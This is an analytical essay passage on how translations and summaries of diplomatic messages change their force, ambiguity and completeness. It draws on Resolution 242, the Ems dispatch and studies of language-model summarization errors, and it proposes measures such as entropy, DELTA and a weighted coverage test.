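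Where the versions do differ, readers have to say how firm they are. One group rates the sources and another the renderings, from 0 (free to do as it likes) to 10 (fully bound). The signed shift for a sentence is the average rating of the rendering minus that of the source, so a plus means that the translation made the message firmer. Invented results might look like this:

| Version | Source | Rendering | Signed shift |
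|---|---|---|---|
| "may notify" | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| "should notify" | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| "will notify" | 7.0 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| "shall notify" | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

The average shift is zero even though the translation has cut the gap between "should" and "will" from 3 points to 1, so that a promise now reads much like a recommendation. The report should therefore give the shift for each step, and never only the average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and each group has 20 readers, chance will often produce shifts of 0.5, but seldom one of 1.5.

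As with force, the ratings should come with a concrete question, such as "If no notice comes, has the ministry broken a promise?" For hedges about likelihood, readers can say how many times out of a hundred they would expect an event that a message calls "unlikely", and the two groups' answers should agree. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people attach fairly consistent numbers to five such phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

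Using a model to rate the messages would be cheaper, but models tend to rely too heavily on words like "must" when judging obligations. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that most models identified an obligation in more than 90% of one dataset when the sentences contained such words, and in fewer than half when they didn't. A judge with this bias might rate the Italian Article 17 as harmless because it uses "consents" rather than a word like "must".

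## Deliberate ambiguity

Officials sometimes choose words because readers will disagree about what they mean. A translator who makes such words clear changes the message, even if every fact is right and the new version is easier to read.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and evasion

Suppose a negotiator asks a government whether it will free its prisoners of war. The government can avoid a straight answer in several ways:

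| Reply | Type | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "We will release the wounded officers and soldiers." | Ambiguous | Whether unhurt soldiers go home too |
| "We will release the prisoners soon." | Vague | How long "soon" is |
| "We have always treated prisoners humanely." | Evasive | Whether anyone goes home |

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have a single meaning with fuzzy edges. Some words are both. "Harmful" can refer to physical or emotional harm, and emotional harm has no sharp boundary. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026), a study of Romanian presidents' answers to interviewers, describes an evasive reply as one that engages with a question but withholds the information requested. When asked whether forests were a matter of national security, one president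 replied that they were a matter of national spirit.

A translator should give an ambiguous sentence a wording with the same two readings, give a vague one a wording with about the same borderline cases, and leave the question behind an evasive one as unanswered as the original did.

Rivals use open wording because it lets both accept one text and defend it at home, though it postpones their disagreement. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on two large public discussions, expecting ambiguous statements to win support from opposing camps. They found no such effect, and ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement instead. However, the participants had no government telling them which meaning to adopt, and in diplomacy ambiguous wording wins much of its support through that explanation at home.

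### Resolution 242

In the war of June 1967 Israel captured the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which Britain had sponsored and drafted in English. One of its principles is the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The Soviet Union had wanted the text to refer to all the territories. Britain left out both "all" and "the", and its foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament in 1969 that the omission of "all" was deliberate.

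The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which reads as "from the occupied territories" because *des* here combines *de* ("from") and *les* ("the"). Right after the vote, the French representative told the Council that the French text was as authentic as the English and left no room for ambiguity. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, answered that the resolution "says what it says" and does not say what it had consciously avoided saying.

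Lawyers who think the resolution allows a partial withdrawal rely on this drafting history. They add that the Council negotiated over the English text, and that the resolution's call for "secure and recognized boundaries" suggests the parties would negotiate new lines.

Lawyers who think Resolution 242 requires a full withdrawal point to the preamble, which stresses that states may not acquire territory by war. They also borrow a rule from treaty law that when two authentic texts differ, the reader should adopt the meaning that best reconciles them. The French text fits a full withdrawal and the English fits a full or a partial one, so a full withdrawal reconciles the two. English also doesn't need "the" or "all" to cover everything. The legal writer John McHugo gives the example of a park sign reading "Dogs must be kept on the lead near ponds", which nobody would take to mean that some dogs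 may run free.

The argument from the French text is weaker than it looks. French uses the definite article in many places where English leaves it out, so *des territoires* is less emphatic than "all the territories" would have been. The drafting history is also weaker evidence than those who cite it suggest, because it shows that Britain refused to promise a full withdrawal, but not that the Council approved Israel's keeping any particular piece of land.

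Egypt, Jordan and Israel all accepted the resolution. Israel would probably have rejected "all the territories", and the Arab governments would certainly have rejected "some territories". The resolution later served as a basis for the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, but the dispute over the West Bank continues. A checker who looked only for factual errors would have approved the French version, although it narrowed the phrase that every delegation had fought over.

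### "Very sorry"

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The American plane made an emergency landing there, and China held the 24 crew members while it demanded an apology, using the word *daoqian*, which admits fault. The American government blamed the fighter and refused.

The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, ended the standoff with a letter dated 11 April, and the crew left the next day. He asked the foreign minister to tell the Chinese people and the pilot's family that "we are very sorry for their loss", and wrote that the Americans were also "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. In English, "sorry" can express sympathy or accept blame. Chinese has separate expressions for these, so any translator had to choose. Press accounts at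 the time reported that the American embassy's own Chinese version used *feichang wanxi*, an expression of great pity, for the pilot's death. Chinese official media used *shenbiao qianyi*, a deep expression of apology or regret, which shares a character with *daoqian* but is less explicit. Chinese newspapers could therefore report an apology that Washington insisted it had not made.

The Chinese media's version was not faithful, judged by comparing the two sides' readers. If asked "Does the writer accept blame for the collision?", Chinese readers would probably have answered yes more often than American ones. Yet this gap helped both governments end the dispute. They knew about it and chose to accept it, as they had with "acknowledges" in 1979. A translator or model that created such a gap on its own initiative would be making policy without either side knowing.

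The letter also concerned something that had already happened. Once the crew was home, nobody had to act on the word "sorry" again, so the two governments could go on disagreeing about what it meant without consequence. Wording that governs future conduct has to remain acceptable to both sides when somebody acts on it.

### The Islamabad memorandum

On 17 June 2026 President Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum, mediated by Pakistan, to end the war that had begun on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Within days the two governments were explaining it differently, especially on whether ships would have to pay to use the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil. The cause could be a mismatch between two texts, as with the Treaty of Wuchale, or two interpretations of the same wording.

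Several press reports described an Iranian version and an American version of the memorandum. Anadolu Agency's *US, Iranian versions of memorandum reveal shared roadmap to end war* (2026) apparently compared the Iranian text with an American outline. It lists details that the Iranian text supposedly adds, including 60 days of free passage, on-site dilution of enriched uranium and Lebanon's sovereignty. All of these are also in the English text that an American official read aloud to reporters, printed in Axios' *READ* (2026), and in the copy in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

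A better comparison sets NPR's English beside the Persian text of the first eight paragraphs, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik Iran published the same day:

| Subject | English | Persian, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Charges in the strait | "with no charge for 60 days only" | "without charge, only for 60 days" |
| Other Gulf states | Iran holds its dialogue with Oman "in discussions with" them | Iran holds a dialogue with Oman and also "exchanges views" with them |
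| Lebanon | "ensuring" its sovereignty, in a phrase loosely attached to the sentence | The parties undertake to "guarantee" its sovereignty |
| Reconstruction of Iran | A plan "with at least USD 300 Billion" | A plan "with the provision of at least 300 billion dollars" |
| Nuclear weapons | Iran shall not "procure or develop" them | Iran will not "produce or purchase" them |

The Persian makes the promise about Lebanon firmer and gives Iran's Gulf neighbours a looser role in settling the future of the strait. These differences are small. Sputnik credits its text to American media, so it could be a translation of the English and not the document the presidents signed. However, Xinhua's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026) summarizes in English the text that the agency published, and the summary agrees with Sputnik's text on the first four rows. On nuclear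 weapons, the summary has "develop or purchase", so the last difference may not exist. If it does, it matters, because a government can design a weapon without producing one.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said on 18 June that the parties had signed in both languages. According to China Central Television, he said the Persian text was identical to the English and, in Iran's view, equally valid. He added that an English text alone could have led to slanted translations. The Treaty of Wuchale also stated that its versions agreed, so such an assurance is weak evidence by itself. On the charges, however, the published texts support his claim.

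The dispute over fees is therefore about wording that is the same in both languages. Xinhua's *How Iran and U.S. diverge over interpretation of their deal* (2026) describes a report by Iran's Fars news agency that ships would pass free for 60 days and then pay for security, maritime, environmental and insurance services. The foreign ministry called these service fees, not tolls. Vice President JD Vance said that Washington expected toll-free transit in the long term. The paragraph gives Iran no right to charge after the sixtieth day, but the word "only" would be odd if charges could never follow. The paragraph then ties the strait's future to "applicable international law", which Washington can cite, and to the "sovereign rights of coastal states", which Tehran can cite.

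The clause on Iran's frozen money is similarly ambiguous. The United States commits to making the funds available "upon the implementation" of the memorandum, which could mean when implementation starts or when Iran has done its part. Iranian media expected $12 billion before the technical talks, while Vance said Iran would get nothing until it met its obligations.

We can't tell from the published texts whether the drafters left these points open on purpose. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the treatment of the strait vague and unsatisfactory, and warns that it made another crisis possible. By 13 July renewed fighting was eroding the agreement, partly because of disagreement over the strait, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026). The 60 days ended without a final deal, as the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV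 noted in *Islamabad MoU* (2026). Clearer wording might have prevented the dispute, but it might also have kept the parties from signing.

### Whether models remove ambiguity

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. They accept that people do this too, and that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. They think models are a special case because one model resolves terms in the same way across a vast number of questions, and because users tend to treat its confident prose as final. A court or ministry that fixes a meaning also gives reasons that others can contest, and a model usually offers no such procedure.

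One harm they describe fits diplomacy closely. When people cooperate because a term is open to different readings, fixing its meaning can break up the coalition. A model could do this before any negotiator noticed if it translated "territories" as "all the territories" in a draft that other officials then copied.

The paper supports the argument with examples, such as an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", and judges who asked models for the ordinary meaning of legal terms. The argument shows why collapse would matter, but the paper includes no experiment, so it does not measure how often collapse happens. It also does not study translation.

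The closest measurement comes from Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where political parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and gave each model a passage stating the party's position. In one condition, another model had rewritten the passage to be vague. A panel of three smaller models checked whether each answer was faithful, impartial and suitably uncertain.

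In the German tests, the average score fell from 97% with clear passages to 85% with vague ones. Answers to vague passages did worst on the check for telling the reader that the text left the matter unclear, which only 61% passed. Some answers described positions that the passage did not support.

Replacing the parties' names with labels such as "Party A" slightly improved the answers for most parties but made them worse for one newer party. This suggests that models sometimes fill gaps with prior assumptions about the speaker. Doing so would be dangerous in messages between rivals, because a model that associates a government with hostility could read hostility into a sentence that its diplomats had deliberately left ambiguous. The evidence is indirect, however, because the models were answering questions, not translating. The instructions also let them use outside knowledge, and no human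 checked the scores.

Ștefan and Nisioi did use translation, but for a different purpose. They collected 3,574 questions and answers from official transcripts of five Romanian presidents. Annotators sorted each answer into one of nine types, such as an explicit reply, a deflection, a dodge or an open refusal. The types are grouped into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. The researchers then trained a classifier on similar American interviews and tested it on the Romanian ones, with and without first translating the American data into Romanian. They also tried the reverse. The scores below combine accuracy across all classes and run from 0 to 1.

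| Training data and test | Three broad classes | Nine types |
|---|---|---|
| English data, tested on Romanian | 0.635 | 0.399 |
| English data translated into Romanian, tested on Romanian | 0.665 | 0.412 |
| Romanian data, tested on English | 0.551 | 0.398 |
| Romanian data translated into English, tested on English | 0.477 | 0.358 |

Translation helped a little in one direction and hurt in the other, so the study does not show that translation reliably keeps even the broad class of an answer. The more useful finding is that deflections and dodges received the lowest translation quality scores, while formulaic replies, such as refusals to answer, translated reliably. This makes sense because "I will not comment on that" is a refusal in any language, whereas a deflection works only if the reader notices which part of the question it avoids. The translator was a small version of NLLB-200,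 the same kind of model that left a request for help out of a storm warning, and a current model would probably do better.

Human readers also found deflections hard to label. The three annotators agreed closely on the broad classes (kappa 0.84) but only weakly on deflections (kappa 0.36). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Measuring what stays open

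Suppose one government asks another to admit its inspectors and receives the answer "The time is not right for a visit by your inspectors." Of 100 informed readers, 70 take this as a refusal and 30 as a deferral, meaning that a later request might succeed. Two translators produce different renderings, and 100 readers of the target language judge each one:

| Wording | Refusal | Deferral | Distance from source | Entropy |
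|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: "The time is not right for a visit." | 70% | 30% | – | 0.88 bits |
| Rendering A: "We cannot accept a visit." | 98% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.14 bits |
| Rendering B: "It is too early for a visit." | 30% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.88 bits |

The distance is again total variation distance. Entropy measures how unsettled the readers are as a group:

$$H = -\sum_{r} P(r)\,\log_2 P(r)$$

Entropy is the sum of each reading's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. With two readings, it is 1 bit when readers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The source has an entropy of $-(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3) = 0.88$ bits. Rendering A has only 0.14 bits, so it has lost most of the ambiguity, and the recipient now thinks that asking again is pointless.

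A test of deliberate ambiguity needs to measure both entropy and distance. Rendering B's readers are exactly as divided as the source's readers, but most of them now expect a later yes, so entropy alone would not detect the fault. Distance alone would show that both renderings are faulty, but not that rendering A closed the question.

Dong and colleagues offer a measure that avoids asking people to name a reading. Their score, DELTA, treats ambiguity as disagreement over consequences. Raters see a rule and a concrete case and answer two questions: whether the rule permits the case, and whether it prohibits it. The researchers average the two answers into one verdict per rater. If $\bar{x}_j$ is the average verdict on case $j$, with 1 for permitted and 0 for prohibited, then over $m$ cases

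$$\text{DELTA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} 4\,\bar{x}_j\,(1-\bar{x}_j)$$

The product $2\bar{x}_j(1-\bar{x}_j)$ is the chance that two raters picked at random would disagree about the case. Doubling it gives a score from 0, when all raters agree, to 1, when they split evenly. A 70/30 split scores 0.84 and a 98/2 split scores 0.08.

Resolution 242 shows how this would work for a translation. Suppose raters consider three outcomes: Israel leaves all the land, Israel leaves none, and Israel leaves most of it but keeps a strip of the West Bank. Everyone agrees on the first two cases, which score 0. If readers of the English split evenly on the strip, that case scores 1 and the text scores 0.33. If readers of the French split 90 to 10 against it, the case scores 0.36 and the text scores 0.12. Without the strip case, both texts would score 0, as if they were perfectly clear, so Dong and colleagues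 warn that scores are comparable only within one set of cases and raters.

DELTA also counts a single rater's indecision. If every rater thinks the strip might or might not be permitted, the case scores 1, the same as if half were sure it was permitted and half were sure it was not. This suits diplomatic messages, whose most important reader may be one official who sees both possibilities.

Like entropy, DELTA ignores direction, so renderings that favour opposite readings can get the same score. The researchers also tried replacing people with language models playing stakeholders. The simulated scores correlated with people's scores on 20 university speech policies, the only subject on which they made that comparison. Asking a model to rate ambiguity failed on policies that sounded decisive but divided readers when applied. A ministry should therefore ask a model how a translation applies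 to specific cases, rather than trust its answer on whether the translation "is still ambiguous".

### When grammar forces a choice

A translator can't always keep a sentence ambiguous. An English writer can refer to "territories" without an article, but a French translator has to choose between *des territoires* and *de territoires*. The English "sorry" has no exact Chinese counterpart, and a Chinese sentence without a subject may force an English translator to name one. A duty to preserve ambiguity seems impossible to meet in such cases.

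The objection holds for single words but often fails for whole sentences, because a translator can recast a sentence and drafters can change the source before anyone signs it. Even when every possible translation favors one reading, some favor it less than others. The UN's translators could have shown both French versions to informed readers and used the one whose readers split between interpretations most like readers of the English. In such cases, the translator's duty is to keep the difference between the two groups' interpretations as small as the language allows, which a translator can do.

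For the remaining cases, the usual advice is to flag the problem and offer alternatives. A note to a French minister might read: "The English does not specify how much territory. French requires an article, and the one used here suggests all of it." Such a note has little downside when the translation goes to the translator's own employer, and it keeps the employer from basing policy on an article the sender never wrote. Language models can write these notes when the operator asks for them, but the result on vague party positions suggests that they often won't do so unprompted.

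The advice works less well in other settings. A signed text has no room for translator's notes, and a note that spells out two readings may reopen an agreement that depended on leaving them unstated. A mediator who passes on a flagged message may push the recipient to demand an answer that the sender was avoiding. A busy reader would learn to skip flags if there were too many, and on a hotline there may be no time to read them. A suspicious reader given two meanings may believe the worse one.

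Who sees the note therefore matters as much as whether one exists. A linguist or a model should put its doubts in a separate memo to its own side and keep the rendering as open as the language permits. For a text that both sides will sign, it is better to draft both language versions together, so that each government sees the choices translation forces while it can still object. Iran insisted on signing a Persian version in June 2026, which gave it that chance. The wording on charges matched, but the two governments still disagreed about what happened on the sixty-first day.

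## Summaries and paraphrases

A summary has to leave out most of a message, so it needs a different standard of completeness from a translation, where leaving out a sentence is a mistake. A workable standard is that the recipient should give the same answer after reading the summary as she would after reading the whole message. For example, a six-page note about a border incident can be cut to four lines without harm if the rest is history that her ministry already knows, but not if the rest includes an offer of compensation.

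A summary should keep the points its reader needs to make a decision. An admiral choosing whether to send a ship needs the position of the incident, while a finance minister needs the sum on offer. A model told only to "summarize this" has to infer who the reader is. A paraphrase restates the whole message in other words, so it should keep every point.

### The Ems dispatch

In July 1870 France and Prussia were quarrelling over Spain's offer of its throne to Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia. France did not want a Hohenzollern on its southern border, and on 12 July Leopold's father withdrew his son's candidacy. The next morning, on instructions from Paris, the French ambassador, Count Vincent Benedetti, approached the king on the promenade at Ems, a spa town, and asked him to promise never to approve a Hohenzollern candidacy again, but Wilhelm refused.

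Heinrich Abeken, an official travelling with the king, telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, in Berlin. He added that the king would let Bismarck decide whether to tell the press and Prussia's embassies about the demand and its rejection. Bismarck cut the telegram to about half its length and released it that evening.

| Point | Abeken's telegram | Bismarck's version |
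|---|---|---|
| Background | None | Spain had already officially told France that the prince had withdrawn |
| The demand | Benedetti wanted a promise for all time, and became very pushy about it | Benedetti wanted a promise for all time |
| The king's answer | He refused, rather sternly in the end, because nobody can make such a promise | Missing |
| The prince's letter | It reached the king later that day and confirmed the withdrawal | Missing |
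| The end of the contact | The king decided not to see Benedetti again. An aide told him that the letter had come and that the king had nothing further to say | The king then refused to see Benedetti again. An aide told him that the king had nothing further to say |

Nearly every statement in Bismarck's version was true. The king had refused to see the ambassador again, and Abeken's telegram also linked that refusal to the French demand. But in Abeken's telegram, the king had nothing further to say partly because the letter had answered the question. Bismarck left out the letter, which turned a report that the matter was closed into a public rebuff of the ambassador.

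Bismarck also removed the telegram's two harshest phrases, which described Benedetti's pushiness and the king's sternness. A program that counted hostile words would rate his version milder than the original.

Bismarck wrote a new opening that made the French demand look more unreasonable, though he claimed in his memoirs that he had only struck words out. He also recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, compared the original to a call for a parley and the new version to a fanfare. Translation then made things worse, because the French press printed *adjudant*, a non-commissioned officer, for the king's *Adjutant*, an aide-de-camp. The king therefore seemed to have sent a very junior soldier to turn the ambassador away.

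The case meets the conditions that the *mokusatsu* story does not. Both texts survive, and the French government read the short one before it decided on war. On 14 July the ministers in Paris agreed to call up the reserves, wavered, and settled on war that night after learning that Bismarck had sent his text to foreign capitals. France declared war on 19 July.

Historians seldom blame the telegram alone for the war. Josef Becker argued that Bismarck had been working towards war since he took up the Spanish candidacy. Eberhard Kolb put more of the responsibility on the French ministers, who asked for a humiliating promise after they had already won the main point. On either account, the crisis was well under way before the telegram. The ministers also believed the newspapers even though they had Benedetti's reports, which described no insult. The full text would probably have helped the ministers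 who wanted peace, but nobody can show that it would have prevented the war.

### Why interpreters leave things out

The psychologist Henri Barik classified simultaneous interpreters' departures from a speech as omissions, additions and substitutions. The examples here are invented renderings of "Our patrols will stay south of the river for now, because the floods have cut the road."

| Class | What the interpreter does | Example |
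|---|---|---|
| Omission | Skips a word, loses a passage she did not understand or had no time for, or squeezes two clauses into one | "Our patrols will stay south of the river." |
| Addition | Puts in a qualifier, a detail or a link between statements | "Our patrols will stay south of the river for now, as you asked, because the floods have cut the road." |
| Substitution | Replaces the meaning with another, slightly or grossly different | "Our patrols will stay south of the river for now, because the floods may cut the road." |

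This omission makes a temporary arrangement sound like a promise. An added link, like the one in the merged Gulf of Tonkin intercepts, is easy to miss.

According to Korpal (2012), in *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act*, Barik accepted omitting only articles, connectives and fillers such as "well" and "you see". Even this standard may allow too much in messages between rivals, since hedges and fillers in a witness's testimony affect how sure jurors think the witness is.

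Barik's classes describe what went wrong but not why. Daniel Gile's Effort Models offer a cause. An interpreter working simultaneously has to listen, speak, and hold in short-term memory whatever she has heard but not yet translated. Each of these Efforts uses attention, and so does coordinating them:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{listening}} + C_{\text{memory}} + C_{\text{production}} + C_{\text{coordination}}$$

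Gile's tightrope hypothesis is that the total load on an interpreter is usually close to the most she can manage, so a small extra load, such as an unfamiliar name, can make her drop something. The loss may even come a sentence later, after she has used her attention on the name. Gile does not mean the total as exact arithmetic.

Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, asked ten professionals to interpret 100 seconds of a press conference from English into French, in which the new head of Kodak spoke on a general subject. Gile counted only flagrant errors and omissions, and at least two other interpreters confirmed each one. These errors and omissions occurred in 17 passages. In eight of the passages, only one or two interpreters went wrong, so those eight can't have been very hard in themselves.

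The interpreters then interpreted the same speech again. Most improved, but six of the nine with a usable second recording lost something they had rendered correctly minutes earlier. One changed "perhaps" to "certainly". The sample is small, but a lack of skill or knowledge can't easily explain that slip.

Limited attention does not explain all of Gile's results. Seven of the ten interpreters dropped or altered the speaker's admission that he did not know everything about the products. That sentence is easy to translate, and some interpreters may have thought it unimportant.

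Korpal tested whether interpreters leave things out on purpose. Eleven trainees and six professionals interpreted two English speeches into Polish, one slow and one fast. The speeches contained 19 passages that Korpal expected interpreters to cut, such as repetitions, fillers and digressions. Even at the slow speed, the trainees omitted about eight of the 19 on average, and the professionals about seven. At the fast speed the averages were about ten and nine, though the professionals' increase could be chance, since there were only six of them. When asked to rate their reasons for omitting things from 1 (overload) to 7 (choice), both groups averaged a little over 4, so both overload and choice seem to have played a part.

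Korpal also cites Anthony Pym, a translation scholar, who distinguishes low-risk omissions from high-risk ones. Dropping the repeated "hundreds of e-mails" from a speech about a book carries little risk. In a message between governments, the risk of an omission depends on what the recipient would have done with the missing words.

Gile's tightrope hypothesis does not apply to a language model summarizing a written message, because the model doesn't have to keep up with a speaker and the whole text stays available while it writes. A similar limit does apply when a model interprets live speech, because it has to start before the speaker finishes, and when a document is too long for the model to take in at once. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that the models of that time used information at the start or end of a long input better than information in the middle.

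For a note of a page or two, however, the model's omissions come from selection. The operator sets a length, and the model writes the summary that its training makes most probable. Gile's interpreters mostly lost different passages, so a colleague listening in could have caught many of the losses. But two runs of one model probably share preferences about what to drop, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a summary is faithful.

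### What models do to the texts they summarize

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that language models tend to broaden conclusions when they summarize research, for example by changing "the drug reduced symptoms in these patients" to "the drug reduces symptoms". They had ten models write 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles and compared each summary with its source. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of containing a broad generalization were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries by human experts.

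Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made their results worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Lower temperature settings helped, and Anthropic's Claude models did best.

The same tendency to overgeneralize would be dangerous in a ceasefire. A summary could turn "Our units in the northern sector held their fire on Monday," which describes one day in one place, into "Their units are holding their fire," which sounds like a policy. Nobody has run this experiment on diplomatic messages, and models may generalize more when summarizing scientific abstracts than diplomatic notes. Models have also changed since early 2025. The study is still a good reason to test whether every summary keeps the original's limits of time, place and number.

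For *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC articles, 19% introduced factual errors. One answer about the Middle East described Iran as showing "restraint" and Israel's actions as "aggressive", and attributed this to BBC reporting that had used neither word. If a mediator added such judgments to a message, one of the parties would stop trusting the mediator.

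The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to repeat the test on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

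These figures overstate how often a model distorts a text that an operator gives it, because the assistants had to find their own sources and sometimes relied on old ones. The 20% figure is closer to that rate, but it also includes outdated information. The BBC ran its test in December 2024, and the larger test used the free versions of the assistants available in 2025. A more direct example of failed summarizing is an Apple feature that wrongly summarized news notifications, which Apple withdrew in January 2025, according to a report carried by KVIA, a Texas television station.

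Messages often pass through several summaries, from an embassy to a ministry to a minister's briefing. If each step independently has a 95% chance of keeping a given point, the chance that the point survives $n$ steps is $0.95^n$, which is 77% after five steps and 60% after ten. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), by Amr Mohamed and colleagues, had small open models translate English documents into another language and back up to 100 times. Errors accumulated, with little lost through French but a great deal through Thai. Lower temperatures and tighter instructions slowed the loss.

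Jérémy Perez and colleagues, in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), had models rewrite texts in a chain and tracked how hostile, positive, difficult and long the texts became. The texts drifted towards typical values, more strongly for hostility than for length, and loose instructions led to more drift than a request to rephrase. A firm protest passed along such a chain could end up with the tone of an ordinary letter. Real messages don't go through 100 translations, but even in a chain of three, it helps to write each summary from the original rather than from the previous summary.

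### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI error had nearly caused a clash between the United States and China (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An intelligence report circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), American forces prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report, which a special operations analyst had written with the help of AI, and found that a chatbot had "inaccurately identified" the cargo.

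Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

The chatbot invented the false claim, or at least inferred it wrongly. The Chinese ship's manifest may well have been in Chinese, but none of the accounts mentions a translation or a language error. The write-up paraphrased the chatbot's answer and seems to have repeated the false claim faithfully, so a checker could have found the error only by comparing the report with the original intelligence.

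The write-up apparently left out that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Officials called off the operation after learning this and checking the claim. Under the standard for summaries, the source of the identification mattered because it changed the recipient's answer. It is unknown whether the AI dropped this fact or the analyst never mentioned it.

CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command had no immediate comment for The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Other outlets retold the story without adding evidence, so their coverage does not make it more certain.

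The retellings show how a paraphrase can change the meaning of its source in a single step. Three from the following few days are TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

| CNN's account | Retelling | What changed |
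|---|---|---|
| The military planned to "intercept" the ship | TechSpot: the military "nearly attacked" it | The act became more violent |
| Officials discovered that an analyst had used AI | The Jerusalem Post: an analyst made the discovery | The roles changed places |
| One source thought the report "almost started a war" | TechSpot: the headline states this as fact | The speaker disappeared |
| The chatbot "inaccurately identified" the cargo | The Maritime Executive: it "made up a conclusion" | A mistake became a fabrication |

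### A coverage test

A ministry can check a summary against the points that would affect its answer. The test has four steps:

1. Before anyone sees the summary, two people who know the dispute list the points in the source, one claim to a line.
2. Informed readers see the source with one point deleted and write down how they would reply. The weight of the point is the number of readers in 100 whose reply changes.
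3. A checker marks each point as kept, missing or distorted in the summary.
4. The checker then reads the summary against the source, looking for claims that have no basis there.

The coverage score is the weight of the points kept, divided by the total weight:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Here is an invented message to try it on:

*On Tuesday your coast guard detained our trawler with nine crew aboard. We accept your assurance that they are unharmed. We ask you to release them by Friday. If you do not, we will suspend the fisheries talks. Our deputy minister can meet yours at any time before then.*

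| Point | Weight |
|---|---|
| The coast guard detained the trawler and nine crew on Tuesday | 5 |
| The sender accepts that the crew are unharmed | 15 |
| The sender asks for their release by Friday | 80 |
| Otherwise the sender will suspend the fisheries talks | 60 |
| The deputy minister can meet before then | 40 |

The detention weighs little because the recipient already knows about it. The weights add up to 200.

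Three models summarize the message for the recipient's minister:

- **Summary A:** "They ask us to release the crew by Friday and will otherwise suspend the fisheries talks."
- **Summary B:** "They accept that the nine crew of the trawler we detained on Tuesday are unharmed, but demand their release by Friday or they will end all talks. Their deputy minister can meet ours before then."
- **Summary C:** "On Tuesday we detained their trawler with nine crew. They accept that the crew are unharmed, ask us to release them by Friday, and will otherwise suspend the fisheries talks. Their deputy minister can meet ours before then. Their patience is running out."

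| Summary | Kept | Missing | Distorted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 0% | Nothing |
| B | 30% | 0% | 70% | Nothing |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0% | "Their patience is running out." |

Summary A repeats Bismarck's method by including only true statements and leaving out the conciliatory parts. Summary B mentions every point but turns a request into a demand and a suspension into a rupture. A checker who looked only for missing topics would give it full marks. Summary C has perfect coverage but ends with an invented threat. The organisers can weigh an addition in the same way as a point, by inserting it into the source and counting how many readers change their reply.

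Evaluators should reject any summary that loses, distorts or adds something that would change the answers of more than a set share of readers, perhaps 10 in 100. A pass mark for the average would be a mistake. Summary A scores 70%, but it should fail solely because it omits the offer to meet, without which 40 readers in 100 would answer differently.

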